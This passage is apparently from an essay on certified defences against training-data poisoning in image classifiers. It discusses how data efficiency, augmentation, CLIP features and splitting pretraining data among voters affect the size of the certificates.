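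One of those problems resembles training a head on perfect fixed features. The extractor already groups the pictures by class, so the learner only has to find out which class each group is. With $K$ classes this takes on the order of $K$ examples, and an attacker must poison a share of the data on the order of $1/K$ to break every defence. In CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, that could be thousands of pictures.

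If the conjecture is right, builders can get larger certificates by using learners that need less data. Wang, Levine and Feizi roughly doubled the certificates of partition voting on CIFAR-10, and more than tripled them on traffic signs, by changing only how they augmented the training images. CLIP features produced a much larger gain for bagging, but they were trained on 400 million image-text pairs that the certificate doesn't cover. In the extreme case, a zero-shot classifier uses no downstream examples, so downstream poisoning can't change its predictions, but it depends entirely on its pretraining data.

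To extend the guarantee to the pretraining data, a builder could split that data too and train a separate extractor for each voter, so that one poisoned pair could change only one vote. Splitting CLIP's 400 million pairs among 50 voters would give each extractor eight million, but among 1,000 voters, each would get only 400,000, far fewer than the three million in Conceptual Captions.
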